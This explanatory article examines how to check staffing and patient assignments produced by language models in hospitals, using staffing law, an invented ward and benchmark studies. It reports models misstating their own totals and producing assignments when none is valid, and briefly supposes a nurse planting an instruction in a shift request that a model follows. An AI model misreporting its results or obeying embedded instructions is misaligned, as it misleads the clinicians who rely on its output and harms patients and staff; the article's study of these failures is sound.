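# Checking staffing and task assignments made by language models in clinical care

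## Clinical allocation decisions and the rules they must obey

Clinical staff allocation means deciding which people care for which patients, and when. Hospitals do it several times a day. A manager can now give a list of staff, patients and rules to a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text piece by piece, and ask it for an assignment, which states who takes which patient, shift or task. The assignment may read well and still give one nurse seven patients where the law permits five. Catching such an error before the shift starts requires knowing which decision is being made, where its rules come from and what form they take.

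### Four decisions

People use "staffing" for at least four decisions. The first is how many nurses a ward needs. The second is the roster, the plan of who works which shift over days or weeks. The third, made at the start of each shift, is how to divide the patients among the nurses who have turned up. The fourth, which a nurse makes during the shift, is which tasks to hand to a colleague with a lower licence or none.

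Nurse managers mostly make the first decision, using expert judgment. Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, note that hospitals often combine this judgment with tools for measuring the need, such as the UK's Safer Nursing Care Tool. The ward's manager usually draws up the roster as well. The charge nurse, who runs the ward for a shift, typically divides up the patients. The Minnesota Senate's *Quality Patient Care Act* (2025), a bill as introduced, lists "assigning patients to nurses in the oncoming shift" among a charge nurse's duties. The registered nurse responsible for the patient handles delegation.

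People who assign clinical staff describe the work as more than arithmetic. One manager interviewed for *What Is the Meaning of Patient-Centered Decision-Making for a Middle Nurse Manager?* chose each patient's nurse by skill and discussed the choice with the team. Much of the information behind such a choice is not recorded in any database, which limits what a program can check.

### What thin staffing and bad matches do to patients

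Patients on thinly staffed wards die somewhat more often. Morioka and colleagues linked the records of 77,289 admissions to the daily nurse rosters of 82 general wards in nine Japanese hospitals, for the year to March 2020. They counted a stay as understaffed if its average nursing hours per patient per day fell below the ward's median for the year. Patients with understaffed stays were sicker on arrival (more of them came by ambulance, for example), so the researchers paired as many of them as possible with patients whose stays were adequately staffed and who were similar in age, diagnosis, severity of illness and many other characteristics.

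That gave 28,846 pairs. In the understaffed group, 3.1% of patients died in hospital, against 2.8% in the other group, or roughly one extra death in 300 stays. The understaffed group had 4.06 nursing hours per patient per day against 4.53, a modest difference of about 28 minutes. Understaffed patients also stayed longer, 14.6 days against 13.8. When Morioka and colleagues analysed the shifts separately, the gap in deaths appeared for day shifts (3.2% against 2.8%) but not for evenings and nights (3.1% against 3.0%, a difference chance could easily produce).

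The study is large and careful, but observational. Pairing removes only the differences that hospital records capture, so missing nurses may not be the whole cause. The study also measures nurses' hours on the ward but not how they divided the patients among themselves.

The evidence on bad matches is much thinner, and a good part of it is nurses' own accounts. A cardiac nurse quoted in *They don’t know what it’s really like* described having five ordinary heart-monitoring patients plus two who needed a higher level of care, with no adjustment to the assignment. A bad match can hurt patients in different ways. For example, a nurse without chemotherapy training may miss the start of a reaction, and a nurse who goes back and forth between an infected patient and one whose immune system is not working can carry the infection to the second patient.

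### Where the rules come from

The most explicit rules are laws, and California's are the best known. The state passed its staffing law in 1999. As Aiken (2025), in *Safe Staffing*, recounts, the health department then spent three years gathering evidence and holding hearings before the numbers took effect in January 2004. Medical and surgical wards started at six patients per nurse and moved to five a year later, where they remain. The California Department of Public Health's *General Acute Care Hospital Relicensing Survey*, a handbook for inspectors whose 2016 edition reprints the regulation, has these limits among others:

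| Unit | Most patients per licensed nurse |
|---|---|
| Critical care | 2 |
| Labour and delivery (active labour) | 2 |
| Step-down (between intensive and ordinary care) | 3 |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 4 |
| Paediatrics | 4 |
| Emergency department | 4; for critical care patients, 2; for critical trauma patients, 1 |
| Medical/surgical | 5 |
| Psychiatric | 6 |

A checking program would have to apply the regulation's definitions as well as its numerical limits, which are the easier part. A patient counts toward a nurse's total if that nurse is responsible for the patient's care, so a colleague who steps in for one short, specific task does not take on an extra patient. A charge nurse counts as one of the available nurses only while giving direct care. The limit applies at all times, including meal breaks, and the regulation forbids averaging across the nurses on a unit or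 over time.

Whether an assignment passes can depend on whether the ratio applies to each nurse or to the ward average. Aiken notes that Australian states generally use a ward average, so five nurses for twenty patients is acceptable even if one nurse has more than four, as long as others have fewer. If five nurses take 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 patients, the assignment passes under a ward average of four but fails under a limit of four for each nurse. The instruction "one nurse to four patients" in a prompt doesn't specify which rule applies.

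The best evidence for ratio laws comes from Queensland, which applies its ratio as an average. Evaluators there compared 27 public hospitals that had to meet a ratio with 41 that did not. Workloads in the first group fell by nearly one patient per nurse, and the evaluators estimated that this led to 145 fewer deaths within two years. Aiken, who argues for ratios, treats this evaluation as the gold standard. It is good evidence for having a ratio, but it doesn't settle whether California's stricter way of counting works better.

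California's ratio is also only a minimum. Hospitals must score each patient's acuity, meaning how much nursing care the patient needs, and add staff when the scores require it. The penalty for falling below the minimum is $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each one after that, according to the California Hospital Association (2025).

Other states have different rules. According to Matthews-Peacher and Brown's *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report*, Oregon passed ratios for twelve kinds of unit in 2023, and Massachusetts limits intensive care to one or two patients per nurse, depending on how stable the patients are. Several states have no general ratio and rely on hospital committees to write staffing plans. The same model-made assignment could therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another.

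A second set of rules comes from each worker's licence, which has a scope of practice defining what its holder may lawfully do. In California, a registered nurse must personally assess each patient every shift, but may delegate much of the remaining care within the limits of the other person's licence and proven competence. Only registered nurses may do triage in an emergency department. Licensed vocational nurses, called practical nurses in most other states, may make up at most half of the licensed nurses on a unit.

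Union contracts add staffing rules to those set by law. Oregon requires a hospital's staffing plan to include staffing terms from earlier union agreements, unless they conflict with the law. For medical and surgical units, the *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios* table from the union UNAC/UHCP lists 1:4 next to the legal ratio of 1:5. The 1:4 ratio apparently comes from the union's contracts with the Kaiser hospitals. A ward bound by both ratios has to meet the stricter 1:4.

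Allocation decisions must also follow local policy, which some legal rules depend on. California bars a hospital from assigning a nurse to a unit until the nurse has shown competence there, but each hospital writes its own criteria for competence. An LLM therefore needs both the statute and the hospital's list of which nurses have qualified for which units to determine whether a particular nurse may work in the burns unit tonight.

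### The forms that rules take

Sorting rules by source helps people find them. Their form matters more for checking, because it determines how much of the assignment and the hospital's other records a checker has to examine to spot a breach.

- Coverage rules demand that something is never missing. Every patient has a nurse; a Californian emergency department has at least two licensed nurses present whenever it has a patient. Here the fault is an absence, so reading down the assignment line by line won't reveal it. One has to compare the assignment with the full list of patients or posts.
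- Counting rules limit a total. Staffing ratios belong here. Some totals carry weights, as when a ward caps the summed acuity of each nurse's patients. *Optimising Nurse–Patient Assignments* gives the reason for doing so: high-acuity patients tire nurses out, so an assignment should balance them with easier ones. A limit can also depend on who the patients are. The California Department of Public Health's *Emergency Regulations for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (2025) set one nurse for six adults but one for five patients under eighteen.
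- Qualification rules concern one person and one patient, task or unit. They are the simplest to check, provided that the list of certificates is up to date.
- Sequence rules govern order over time: a minimum rest between shifts, a maximum run of nights, no early shift straight after a late one. A new roster can break such a rule on its very first day because of a shift at the end of the previous roster, so the new roster by itself is not enough to go on.
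- Pair rules say that two things may not go together. Two patients may each be fine with the same nurse and still be unsafe as a combination.

### An invented ward

The following ward is invented, and so are its rules. It is small enough to check by hand.

Four nurses share ten patients for one shift. Ana holds a chemotherapy certificate, Ben has no special certificate or restriction, Chloe is a new graduate, and Dev is a practical nurse, with a narrower licence than a registered nurse. Two of the patients need intravenous push drugs, which a nurse injects directly into a vein or an existing line rather than giving them by drip.

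| Patient | Acuity | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 | Chemotherapy; immunosuppressed |
| P2 | 3 | Chemotherapy |
| P3 | 4 | Intravenous push drugs |
| P4 | 2 | Intravenous push drugs |
| P5 | 2 | |
| P6 | 1 | |
| P7 | 4 | |
| P8 | 2 | |
| P9 | 2 | In isolation for an infection |
| P10 | 1 | |

The ward has seven rules:

- R1 (coverage): each patient has exactly one nurse.
- R2 (counting): each nurse has at most three patients.
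- R3 (counting): the total acuity of a nurse's patients is at most 8.
- R4 (qualification): chemotherapy patients go only to Ana.
- R5 (qualification): no patient of acuity 4 goes to Chloe.
- R6 (qualification): no patient on intravenous push drugs goes to Dev.
- R7 (pair): P1 and P9 never share a nurse.

There is no sequence rule, since the example covers only one shift. This assignment satisfies all seven:

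| Nurse | Patients | Number | Total acuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P1, P2, P6 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | P3, P7 | 2 | 8 |
| Chloe | P4, P5, P8 | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | P9, P10 | 2 | 3 |

The rules interact in ways that are easy to miss. Under R4, P1 and P2 go to Ana, which uses 6 of her 8 acuity points. P3 can't go to Chloe because of R5 or to Dev because of R6, and would put Ana over her limit, at 10 points. P3 therefore has to go to Ben, even though Ben appears in none of the rules. P9 can't go to Ana because she already has P1.

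There are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, ways to assign each of ten patients to exactly one of four nurses. Only 718 of them, about one in 1,460, also obey R2 to R7. Someone who ignored these rules would be very unlikely to find an acceptable assignment by luck, even though hundreds exist.

### Hard and soft rules

R1 to R7 are hard rules, which no acceptable assignment may break. An assignment that breaks no hard rule is compliant (benchmark papers tend to say "feasible"). A soft rule is a preference that a planner may trade against others, such as giving a nurse a requested day off or keeping a patient with the same nurse as the day before.

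The invented ward might well want to spread the work evenly. The assignment above is mediocre by that standard, since Ben carries 8 points of acuity and Dev carries 3, but it is still compliant. Planners often give each soft rule a penalty and look for the assignment with the lowest total. Treating hard rules the same way is risky. If giving P1 to an uncertified nurse only adds a large penalty, an assignment that does so can still have the lowest total if it grants enough holiday requests.

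The same rule can be a hard constraint in one place and a soft one in another. "At most five patients per nurse" is law on a medical ward in California, but elsewhere it may be a target that a manager misses on a bad night. The wording alone doesn't show which applies, so whoever writes the request to an LLM has to specify it.

Hard rules can also leave no valid assignment. Suppose Ana calls in sick and a nurse without a chemotherapy certificate covers for her. The ward still has four nurses for ten patients, but under R4 none of them can take P1 or P2. A request is infeasible when, as here, no assignment of the available staff to the patients follows all the rules. Any complete assignment would be wrong, even if it looked sensible, so the right response is to report that the request is infeasible and let a person find another certified nurse, move the patients or postpone the treatment.

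The law allows some flexibility in emergencies. In California, if an unpredictable event changes the number of patients on a unit, the hospital must show that it made prompt efforts to maintain the required staffing. The ratio remains a requirement, and a person must judge whether the emergency and the efforts were real and be accountable for that judgment.

### Obeying the rules, and having the right ones

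Verification means checking whether the output obeys the stated rules, while validation means checking whether those are the right rules and whether the result is fit for the ward. For the invented ward, verification takes a minute with the tables above, and two people who do it properly will agree. Validation requires knowledge of nursing, and people who have that knowledge may still disagree.

P7 shows the difference. P7 has acuity 4, and R5 keeps such patients away from Chloe because she is new. Whoever wrote the rules apparently didn't think to keep the sickest patients away from Dev as well, though his licence is narrower than Chloe's. As a result, 648 of the 718 compliant assignments give P7 to Dev. All 648 would pass verification, but a charge nurse might reasonably reject every one.

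A California hospital could verify the assignment above against all seven rules and still break the law. A registered nurse there would also have to assess P9 and P10 during the shift, because Dev can't do that part alone. R1 requires exactly one nurse per patient and doesn't account for this second nurse.

The data need validating too. R3 caps the sum of the acuity scores, which protects nurses and patients only if the scores reflect how much care each patient needs. Marisa Quinn, who directs infusion nursing at UCSF Health in San Francisco, says in TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* that she found no evidence-based acuity tool for her centres, and that the patient who looks easiest often turns out to be the most work. If P5 needs a 4 but the record has a 2, every total in the example still looks correct, but Chloe has been assigned a patient she shouldn't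 have.

California's regulations require a form of validation. At least once a year, a committee must review whether the hospital's acuity system accurately measures what patients need. At least half the committee's members must be registered nurses who give direct care, and the hospital has thirty days to make any adjustments the review shows are needed. If the acuity scores are faulty, checking an individual assignment more carefully would not replace this review, because the check would use the same scores.

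### What hospitals use now

Hospitals already buy very different kinds of software for these decisions, all called AI. Forecasting software estimates a quantity, such as how many patients will come tomorrow or how many hours of care they'll need, and a manager then makes the choice. Optimisation software searches for a roster or an allocation that satisfies rules somebody has put into mathematical form, often using a solver, a program built for that search. An LLM writes an assignment as text, and this process doesn't guarantee that the assignment obeys the rules. A forecasting tool's good record on a ward is therefore no reason to trust an LLM to make assignments there.

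Published evidence of LLMs making these decisions in working hospitals is very hard to find. Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad (2026), in *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management*, searched five databases, most recently in August 2026, and included 14 primary studies of AI in managing nurses. Four dealt with scheduling. One of those covered a system in routine use, but none measured the performance of such a system against a proper comparison. The only two studies that did were about estimating workload. The only methods named for the scheduling tools are mathematical optimisation and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Only one study used generative AI, the family that includes LLMs, and that was for nursing handovers.

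So the review contains no reported case of an LLM choosing who works or who takes which patient. Some hospitals may still use LLMs this way, since hospitals don't publish everything they try. The search may also have missed studies, because Rezapour-Nasrabad and Nasrollahi-Nasrabad deliberately left out product names such as "ChatGPT", expecting broader terms to find any serious studies.

The closest real example to the invented ward is at UCSF Health's infusion centres. Software from the company LeanTaaS, sold as AI, proposes which nurse should take which patient, and the charge nurse accepts or rejects the proposal. By the hospital's own account, 75% of nurses surveyed said the pacing of their assignments had improved. TechTarget's article doesn't describe the tool as a language model or report any independent evaluation. Scheduling software is used on a larger scale. *AI Comes for Nursing*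 (Wells and Park, 2026) examines several AI tools, including the scheduling program Timpani, which runs in more than 130 HCA hospitals by the company's count, as reported in El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

Informal use is harder to rule out. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Those administrative tasks could easily include pasting the patient list into a chatbot at the start of a shift and asking for a first draft of the assignments, but the figure doesn't show how many charge nurses do this.

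## How language models break stated rules

The invented ward has 718 compliant assignments, and a charge nurse working by hand would probably find one within minutes. An LLM given the same rules in its prompt can fail to find any, and part of the reason seems to be how it generates text.

### Why writing entry by entry is risky

An LLM writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the prompt and everything written so far, and picks one. Earlier tokens stay as written, so an early entry in an assignment can make it impossible to complete the rest within the rules. This is less of a problem in a letter, where a clumsy first sentence rarely makes the rest impossible to write.

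Suppose a model fills in the ward's table one nurse at a time. It gives Ana P1, P2 and P6, then starts Ben's row with P7 and P5, whose acuity totals 6. None of this breaks a rule, but only Ben can take P3, and adding P3 would now bring him to 10 points against a limit of 8. The mistake was giving Ben P5, and it may not show until the model reaches Dev's row with P3 left over. A person would erase P5 from Ben's row and write P3 there. A model that can only add text has to leave P3 out, assign P3 to a nurse who isn't allowed to take them, or start again.

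Rules about totals cause a separate problem. R3 caps the sum of acuity scores, but the table lists only patients' names. To keep Ben's total under 8, the model has to find each of his patients' scores in the prompt and add them up, and it has no running total unless it writes one down. This is manageable with three patients per nurse, but a four-week roster for 50 nurses has 1,400 entries, and no order of writing keeps all the related ones close together. If the model writes the roster day by day, each nurse's entries are 50 apart, and a limit on night shifts depends on all 28 of them. If it writes nurse by nurse, the entries for a single day are 28 apart, and a coverage rule depends on all 50 of those.

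### Filling in the grid in any order

In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing left to right causes language models to break stated rules. They trained two small models of equal size on the same 30,000 example rosters. LLaMA writes left to right. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts from an empty grid, estimates the content of every empty cell at once, and fills in the cell with the highest-confidence estimate. Hard cells can therefore be filled later, once easier ones have narrowed the choice.

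Each roster is a grid of staff by days, with "day", "late", "night" or "off" in every cell. The rules fix some cells, require two cells to match or differ, forbid certain shifts from following each other, and set shift counts per nurse or per day. Each of the 500 test rosters has exactly one correct solution, and a model scored only if it got every cell right. Jeon and colleagues sorted the rosters into four equal groups by the number of conflicts a solver encountered while solving them.

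LLaDA was also given a way to revise its rosters, based on "mean confidence". This is the probability of the most likely value in each empty cell, averaged over all the empty cells. If two cells remain and their most likely values have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, mean confidence is 0.7. When mean confidence stayed too low near the end of a roster, the procedure restarted that roster. On the new attempt, it undid entries that lowered confidence, and at uncertain points it tried several values a few steps ahead before choosing one.

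| Model and method | Easiest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Hardest quarter | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, left to right | 39.2% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| LLaDA, any order | 95.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 73.0% |
| LLaDA, any order with revision | 95.2% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 41.6% | 14.4% | 8.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
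| GPT-5.4, prompted to reason | 91.2% | 67.2% | 31.2% | 14.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.0% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 77.6% | 86.0% |

Revision accounts for little of the large gap between the two small models. LLaDA had already reached 73.0% without revision, which then corrected 19 rosters and made 2 correct ones wrong. When Jeon and colleagues applied revision to every roster instead of only the doubtful ones, the score dropped to 57.4% because it overwrote correct answers.

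The left-to-right model, LLaMA, still performed poorly with more search or more attempts. Keeping several partial rosters going at once raised its score only to 14.8%. On a set of logic puzzles, a program identified exactly which clues the model's answer had broken, and the model could try again up to three times. This raised the model's score only from 34.6% to 36.6%.

This is decent evidence that the order in which a model writes matters, with some limits. LLaMA and LLaDA differ in their original training as well as in how they write, and neither solved any rosters before the special training. A test with one right answer is also harsher than a ward roster with 718 right answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking has the best result in the table, and it also writes left to right but reasons at length before it answers. So a model can overcome the handicap of writing left to right, at least on grids of this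 size.

### Thirteen models without tools

In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) ran a broader test on off-the-shelf models. They took 1,132 problems on factory jobs, projects, university timetables and nurse rosters from collections that scheduling researchers have used for years, and used templates to turn each one into plain English. Thirteen models attempted each problem once, generally with their default settings and without tools. The instructions were to print only the schedule, without reasoning. A program then checked every hard rule.

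GPT-5.5 did best, complying on 55.9% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview followed with 29.5%, and no other model exceeded 25.0%. The average was 15.2%. GPT-5.4 came last, at 3.7%.

Two of the collections consist of nurse rosters. NSPLib is a research library, and INRC comes from the first International Nurse Rostering Competition.

| Collection | Staff and period | Difficulty | GPT-5.5 | Average of 13 models |
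|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPLib | 25 nurses, 7 days | Easy | 100.0% | 27.9% |
| | | Medium | 85.2% | 31.1% |
| | | Hard | 88.5% | 28.7% |
| INRC | 10 to 50 staff, 28 days | Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| | | Medium | 66.7% | 62.4% |
| | | Hard | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Five models complied on 60% or more of the NSPLib rosters and six complied on none, so the averages don't describe any actual model. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a hospital can't judge one model by the average of the others.

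The 1.7% compliance rate on the hard competition rosters may not be due to their size alone. Only four of 234 attempts complied, three by Claude Haiku 4.5 and one by GPT-5.4 mini. Both are small, cheap models, yet the far stronger GPT-5.5 produced no compliant rosters. The results on the medium problems are also odd, because nine of the thirteen models complied on exactly 12 of the 18. GPT-5.5 was one of the nine, and so was Llama 3.3, which solved almost nothing outside this competition. Models of such different strength wouldn't normally get the same score. The problems they failed may share a particular rule, or a quirk in the wording or in the checking program. Sharma and Sharma compared 100 of their prompts with the originals and found no errors, which makes a fault in the wording less likely, but that audit didn't cover the checking program.

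A schedule that obeys all the hard rules can still do poorly on the soft ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 56 compliant schedules, 48 of them nurse rosters. Half of the 56 had scores at least six times the best known result, where lower is better.

### The same rules in a different order

The order of a ward's rules doesn't change their meaning. To test whether it changes models' answers, Sharma and Sharma took 470 of the problems and wrote a plain version and several altered versions of each. One altered version shuffled the order of the rules and other facts. Others changed only the names and setting, or only the phrasing. The last combined all of these changes.

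Many models produced almost no compliant schedules in any version of the problems, so the share of compliant schedules would have hidden most changes. Sharma and Sharma instead counted hard-rule breaches per schedule entry, so a roster with 100 entries and 10 breaches scores 0.10. They then measured how much each problem's score changed, in either direction, between the plain and shuffled versions.

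Some movement would occur with any shuffle, so the test needed a noise control. For 150 of the problems, Sharma and Sharma made three different shuffles and measured how far the score moved from one shuffle to another. They counted a model as affected only if going from plain to shuffled order moved its score clearly more than going from one shuffle to the next. Five models met that standard:

| Model | Typical change, plain to shuffled | Typical change between shuffles |
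|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

Shuffling the rules led to more breaches on some problems and fewer on others, so the result doesn't identify a best order.

A model that isn't in the table may still be sensitive to order. Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical change from plain to shuffled was 0.053, which is larger than GPT-5.4's. It isn't in the table because its typical change between one shuffle and another was larger still, at 0.064. The models ran on settings meant to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the differences between shuffles are presumably also a reaction to the order of the text. Only GPT-5.5 had a typical change of zero on both measures. With most of the other models, two charge nurses who typed in the same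 rules in a different order could get different rule breaches.

Changing the names or the phrasing alone had weaker effects. Rephrasing had an effect larger than the noise on only one model, Llama 4 Maverick, and changing the names and setting had no such effect on any model.

Applying all the changes together lowered compliance more than applying them separately. Average compliance on the 470 problems fell from 26.1% to 21.5%. GPT-5.5, the only model that had looked stable under each change alone, fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. It complied on 106 fewer problems, 98 of which were project schedules. Its overall drop therefore overstates the effect on its nurse rosters, where it went from 80 to 73 of the 80 NSPLib rosters and from 45 to 44 of the 69 competition rosters.

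### Which rules fail most

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 200 business planning tasks, 20 in each of ten areas. They confirmed with a commercial solver that every task had a solution. The models could reason before answering, most of them for tens of thousands of tokens, but had no tools. GPT-5.2-pro complied with the stated rules most often, at 65.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.0% and the others at between 44.5% and 50.5%. Answers that complied were usually good, on average within about 4 to 11% of the best possible cost or profit.

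Two of the ten areas, shift scheduling and crew assignment, resemble clinical staffing. In shift scheduling, where each entry says whether a person works a shift, an average of 70.8% of the six models' answers were compliant, and the best model reached 85.0%. In crew assignment, the average was 0.8%, or one compliant answer in 120. That task requires deciding how many hours each worker spends on each task while covering every task, balancing the workloads and respecting qualifications. Tso and colleagues explain that each of these rules is easy to satisfy alone but that satisfying them all together is difficult. The invented ward, with its certificates and acuity caps, is more like crew assignment than shift scheduling, though it is simpler because each patient is assigned whole rather than divided into hours.

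Tso and colleagues counted 4,314 rule breaches. Project planning produced 1,412 of them, mostly jobs given too little time, and crew assignment produced 1,346, of 38 different kinds. Shift scheduling, vehicle routing and investment portfolios together produced only 615. These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem in the worst areas, because one bad answer can contain dozens of breaches. Every model also made the same timing error on nearly every project planning task, which could be because the tasks left a convention unclear, such as whether a job's last day counts toward its length.

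An older test shows what happens as rules of different types pile up. Jain and Wetter (2025), in *R-ConstraintBench*, gave nine models project schedules with between 1 and 200 ordering rules of the form "this task must finish before that one starts". They then added limits on equipment, periods when equipment was unavailable, earliest starts and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. Finally, they put the same kinds of rules into a story about moving a data centre. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the schedules with more rules:

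| Model | Ordering rules only | All rule types | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.971 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.975 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.919 | 0.289 | 0.282 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that interactions between different types of rules cause most failures, rather than long chains of ordering rules. Grok 4's results support this conclusion, since it handled hundreds of ordering rules but failed on most mixtures of rule types. However, the mixtures are also harder problems, because a simple procedure always finds a valid schedule quickly when there are only ordering rules, and no such procedure is known for the mixtures. GPT-5 and o3 handled the mixtures well but had trouble with the data-centre story, so a good score on abstract problems doesn't guarantee one in a realistic setting.

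Breaking an ordering rule was the most common cause of failed schedules for seven of the nine models, accounting for between 41.6% of failures (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 93.7% (o3). Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed slightly more often by overlapping two tasks that had to stay apart. Exceeding equipment limits never accounted for more than 11.2% of a model's failures. These figures are shares of failures, not failure rates for each type of rule, and a schedule with 150 ordering rules has 150 chances to break one.

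### A catalogue of failures

None of these four studies had a model divide patients among nurses, but they show most of the errors a ward would need to catch.

- People or patients left out. Many of the breaches in crew assignment were tasks that received fewer hours of work than they needed. Sharma and Sharma also recorded what share of the required entries each schedule contained. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffling the rules changed that share by about 15 percentage points or more on a quarter of the problems, which can only happen if the model left out entries in at least one version. On the ward, this would be a patient with no nurse.
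- Miscounts. In ConstraintBench, models choosing which facilities to open tended to open slightly too many and go over budget. They also misreported their own results. Each model stated a wrong total cost, profit or similar figure on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, and GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment with a total 2.3 times the true one. A line under the table that reads "total acuity: 8" is therefore no proof that the total is 8.
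- Broken sequence rules. The breaches in shift scheduling involved fatigue rules and the rest required between consecutive shifts. The ordering failures that Jain and Wetter found are of the same family.
- Invented names. In the bin-packing tasks, which ask for items to go into containers, most of the 691 breaches involved containers that didn't exist. One answer used "b2-1". The form of that name suggests the model was making an extra copy of a listed container, b2. The staffing equivalent would be a second "agency nurse" when only one is coming.
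- Rules dropped from long prompts. Tso and colleagues found vehicle routes that were valid except that they ignored customers' delivery times, and portfolios that aimed for a high return but missed a required minimum in one group of assets. The models had evidently lost sight of a rule. These studies can't show that a long prompt was the cause, since their longer prompts also describe harder problems. Separating the two would take one fixed problem with varying amounts of irrelevant text around it.
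- An assignment produced when none is possible. Every problem in the four studies has a solution, so none of them measures this. The instructions in SCHEDBench would even have penalised the right behaviour, because they told models to print a schedule and nothing else. A high score on any of these tests is therefore no evidence that a model would report an infeasible request, such as the ward's when Ana is off sick. Tso and colleagues have built a method for generating unsolvable tasks but report no results from it.

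### What reasoning and newer models change

Reasoning changes the results more than anything else in these studies. GPT-5.4 got 15.8% right on Jeon and colleagues' nurse rosters when it answered directly. A prompt with a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step and check each rule raised that to 51.0%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version with built-in reasoning, reached 86.0%. On the hardest quarter, the three figures were 0.0%, 14.4% and 77.6%.

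Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model work through the assignments before writing the final table. The model can assign P5 to Ben, find that this leaves no valid assignment for P3, and revise the plan. It can also write down running totals.

This affects how the low scores in SCHEDBench should be interpreted. GPT-5.4 came last there with 3.7%, but the Thinking version of the same release reached 86.0% on the other study's rosters. The problems differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Sharma and Sharma, who left extended reasoning for later work, were plainly not measuring the best the model could do. Some models also use hidden reasoning by default and others don't, which might explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, two releases seven weeks apart. GPT-5.4 did much better on the same kind of problems when it could write code for a solver instead.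 A study of radiotherapy scheduling also reports far better compliance than any of these benchmarks.

Models that reason can still break stated rules. The models in ConstraintBench reasoned at length, and even the best of them broke a rule or gave no usable answer on 35% of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, scored only 34.4% on the nurse rosters. Reasoning also takes time. On factory scheduling problems, GPT-5.4 typically needed 171 seconds with Thinking and 4 seconds without. Sometimes a model reaches its limit while still reasoning and never gives an answer. This failure is easy to notice, and it probably explains most of the 13 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing usable.

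The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Stronger models have come out since and may well follow the rules more often, but they would have to improve a good deal before anyone could skip checking their assignments. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best performer on the nurse rosters, still got 70 of 500 wrong. At that rate, if a ward drew up three assignments a day, about three a week would break a rule.

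## Arbitrary, biased and manipulated choices within the rules

The invented ward's seven rules allow hundreds of different assignments. P6 and P10, for example, both have acuity 1 and no special needs. In the assignment shown earlier, P6 gets Ana, a registered nurse, and P10 gets Dev, a practical nurse, but swapping the two patients would break no rule. A charge nurse might give P10 to Ana because P10 had a bad night. An LLM might give Ana whichever patient comes first in the list, or the one with a man's name, and nobody could tell the reason from the assignment alone.

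The room for unfairness is larger than this example suggests. The following assignment also obeys all seven rules:

| Nurse | Patients | Number | Total acuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P1, P2, P6 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | P3, P4, P5 | 3 | 8 |
| Chloe | P10 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | P7, P8, P9 | 3 | 8 |

Chloe has one easy patient, while Ben and Dev have as many patients and as much acuity as the rules allow. She may have been lucky, the model may be biased towards her name, or she may have written an instruction in her shift request that the model followed. A program that checks the rules would give the same result in all three cases.

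### An audit of nurse allocation

In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how LLMs choose between two equally good nurses. They invented patient requests to a Chinese online service for booking home visits by nurses. Each request involved one of 24 tasks: eight technical (such as drawing blood), eight educational (such as advice on preventing falls) and eight intimate (such as replacing a urinary catheter).

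Each request described a male and a female nurse with the same degree, years of experience, training and safety record, and with comparable workloads. The model scored each nurse's suitability from 0 to 100 and then had to choose Candidate A or Candidate B. Li and colleagues ran every request twice, once with the man as Candidate A and once with the woman. A model that favours men would pick the man both times, while one that favours Candidate A would pick each nurse once.

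Six of the intimate tasks also came in two versions, one with a male patient and one with a female patient. The other two were for women who had just given birth. This made 60 prompts. Li and colleagues sent each prompt three times to each of three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 540 outputs.

The technical and educational tasks produced 288 of these outputs, and the models chose Candidate A in every one. The model had just given both nurses the same score in 285 of them and had scored Candidate A higher in the other three.

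Li and colleagues had expected the models to prefer men for technical work and women for teaching, but found no sign of this. Men got exactly half of each type of task. This even split came entirely from the experiment's design, which made each gender Candidate A half the time, so it is not evidence that the models were fair. A real platform might list its nurses alphabetically or by staff number. If a model always chose the first of two equally suitable nurses, those near the top of the list would get most of the tied jobs.

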